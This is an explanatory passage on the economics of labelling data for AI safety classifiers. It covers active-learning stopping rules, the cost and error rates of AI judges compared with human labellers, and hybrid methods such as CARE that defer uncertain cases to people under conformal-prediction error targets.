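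A designer doesn't know beforehand how quickly more labels will reduce the error. The algorithm by Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn estimates this during labelling. It buys labels for random examples, checks whether the current classifier gets each one right before training on it, and updates its estimates of how fast the error is falling and where it will level off. It stops when the expected improvement is worth less than the labels cost. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues object that these checks are expensive, because random examples teach an active learner less than the ones it would have chosen. They compare 13 stopping rules that need no random test labels, including one that stops when successive classifiers agree almost perfectly about a set of examples. Across nine datasets and three types of classifier, no rule was best for every combination of costs.

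Ending the label requests once the classifier stops changing is risky for safety, because a learner with sampling bias, like the one in Dasgupta's example, can look stable while it keeps misclassifying a whole group.

### Buying labels from an AI model

An AI model can label many more cases than a person can. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about \$4,000 for 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. At that 2023 price, whether GPT-4 was cheaper than a person depended on the task. At a wage of \$20 an hour, a person's label costs less than half a cent if it takes a 0.8-second glance at a video frame, but 67 cents if it takes two minutes of reading a record of an agent's actions.

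AI labels have their own errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic ones, such as verdicts that change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, and describes the rates of both false positives and false negatives as non-trivial. The paper accounts for these rates in its calculation. For example, suppose a model flags 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, and it flags 9% of a new batch. If $p$ is the share of the batch that is dangerous, then $0.9p+0.05(1-p)=0.09$, so $p$ is about 4.7%. This corrects the estimate for the whole batch but doesn't identify the false alarms or the dangerous cases the model missed.

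When labels are used to train a safety classifier, systematic errors in them set a minimum risk that more labels can't reduce. On the $3/n$ curve with $L$ at \$1 million, replacing correct human labels at \$1 each with AI labels at 4 cents raises the best number of labels from 1,700 to about 8,700, and lowers the total cost of labels and expected damage from \$3,500 to \$700. But if the AI model's systematic errors add a permanent risk of 0.28% per decision, expected damage rises by about \$2,800, which cancels the saving.

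Current models can be much less accurate than that. In *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), eight hate-speech detectors had error rates from 14.5% to 44.7% on one set of texts. These rates cover all errors on difficult texts, so they aren't directly comparable to missed dangers per decision, but they are so far above 0.28% that relying on AI labels alone looks unwise when mistakes do serious harm. *Can AI be Easy?* likewise accepts language models as assistants to human labellers but not as authorities.

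### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

A designer can let the AI model label the easy cases and pay people to label the rest. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) do this in *General Hazard Detection* with 3,006 pictures of traffic, building sites and warehouses, which they pair with written safety rules. A model that reads both images and text answers two versions of a question about whether a picture complies with a rule, breaks it or has nothing to do with it. People label the cases where the answers differ or the model has low confidence, and the model's answers serve as labels for the others. This reduced manual labelling by more than 65%, with results comparable to training entirely on human labels.

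The method is weakest when the model confidently makes the same mistake both times, because no person sees it. Before training, the model labelled only two thirds of the cases correctly. Ng and colleagues partly guard against such mistakes by giving the model's label less weight if the most similar human-labelled cases have a different label.

*Careful Judge* adds a guarantee with CARE, a system for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a planned drive will end in a near-collision. CARE learns from past cases where the AI model's answer differed from a person's, and uses them to correct the model's answers in similar cases. If the model was wrong about a pedestrian at one junction, for instance, CARE corrects its answers at similar junctions. CARE then accepts the corrected answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise asks a person, whose answer is final.

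The threshold comes from a form of conformal prediction. To avoid setting labels aside just for testing, CARE trains several copies of its correction, each without some of the labels, and tests each copy on the labels it was trained without. The labelled cases aren't a random sample, so CARE gives each test case a weight that depends on how likely it was to request that label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong final decision stays within the chosen target at every step, even as the system learns.

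A test on 10,000 driving scenarios compared CARE with a method that doesn't learn and sets a threshold on the AI model's original confidence. A more accurate simulation stood in for the person.

| Target for wrong decisions | Share of cases CARE asked about | Share for the method that doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.6% | 100% |
| 3% | 37.7% | 70.5% |
| 5% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 31.7% |

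With a 5% target, CARE asked for a human answer in 44% of the first thousand cases and 26% of the last thousand. Across all four tests, which also covered hate speech, workplace hazards and instructions to robots, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with. In the driving test, collecting more labels at the start increased the total needed. When the method that doesn't learn set aside 40% of the cases for preparation instead of 10%, its total share of human answers at the 5% target rose from 44% to 63%.

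The share of cases left to people rises quickly as the error target gets stricter. It is three quarters at a 1% target, and one wrong decision in a hundred is still far too many for a robot at the top of a staircase. The proof assumes that people always answer correctly and that all cases come independently from one source, so it doesn't cover a robot whose policy changes which cases come up. The working version of CARE also uses approximations, and with one of the hate-speech detectors its error rate was 5.3% against a target of 5%.

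CARE's target counts false alarms and missed dangers together. In the workplace test, 420 of 1,100 video clips showed a hazard, so a system had to recognise hazards to do well. If only one case in fifty were dangerous, a system could call everything safe, request no labels and still meet a 5% target. A separate limit on missed dangers would prevent this, but setting it requires labelled examples of danger, which become harder to find as the agent becomes safer.
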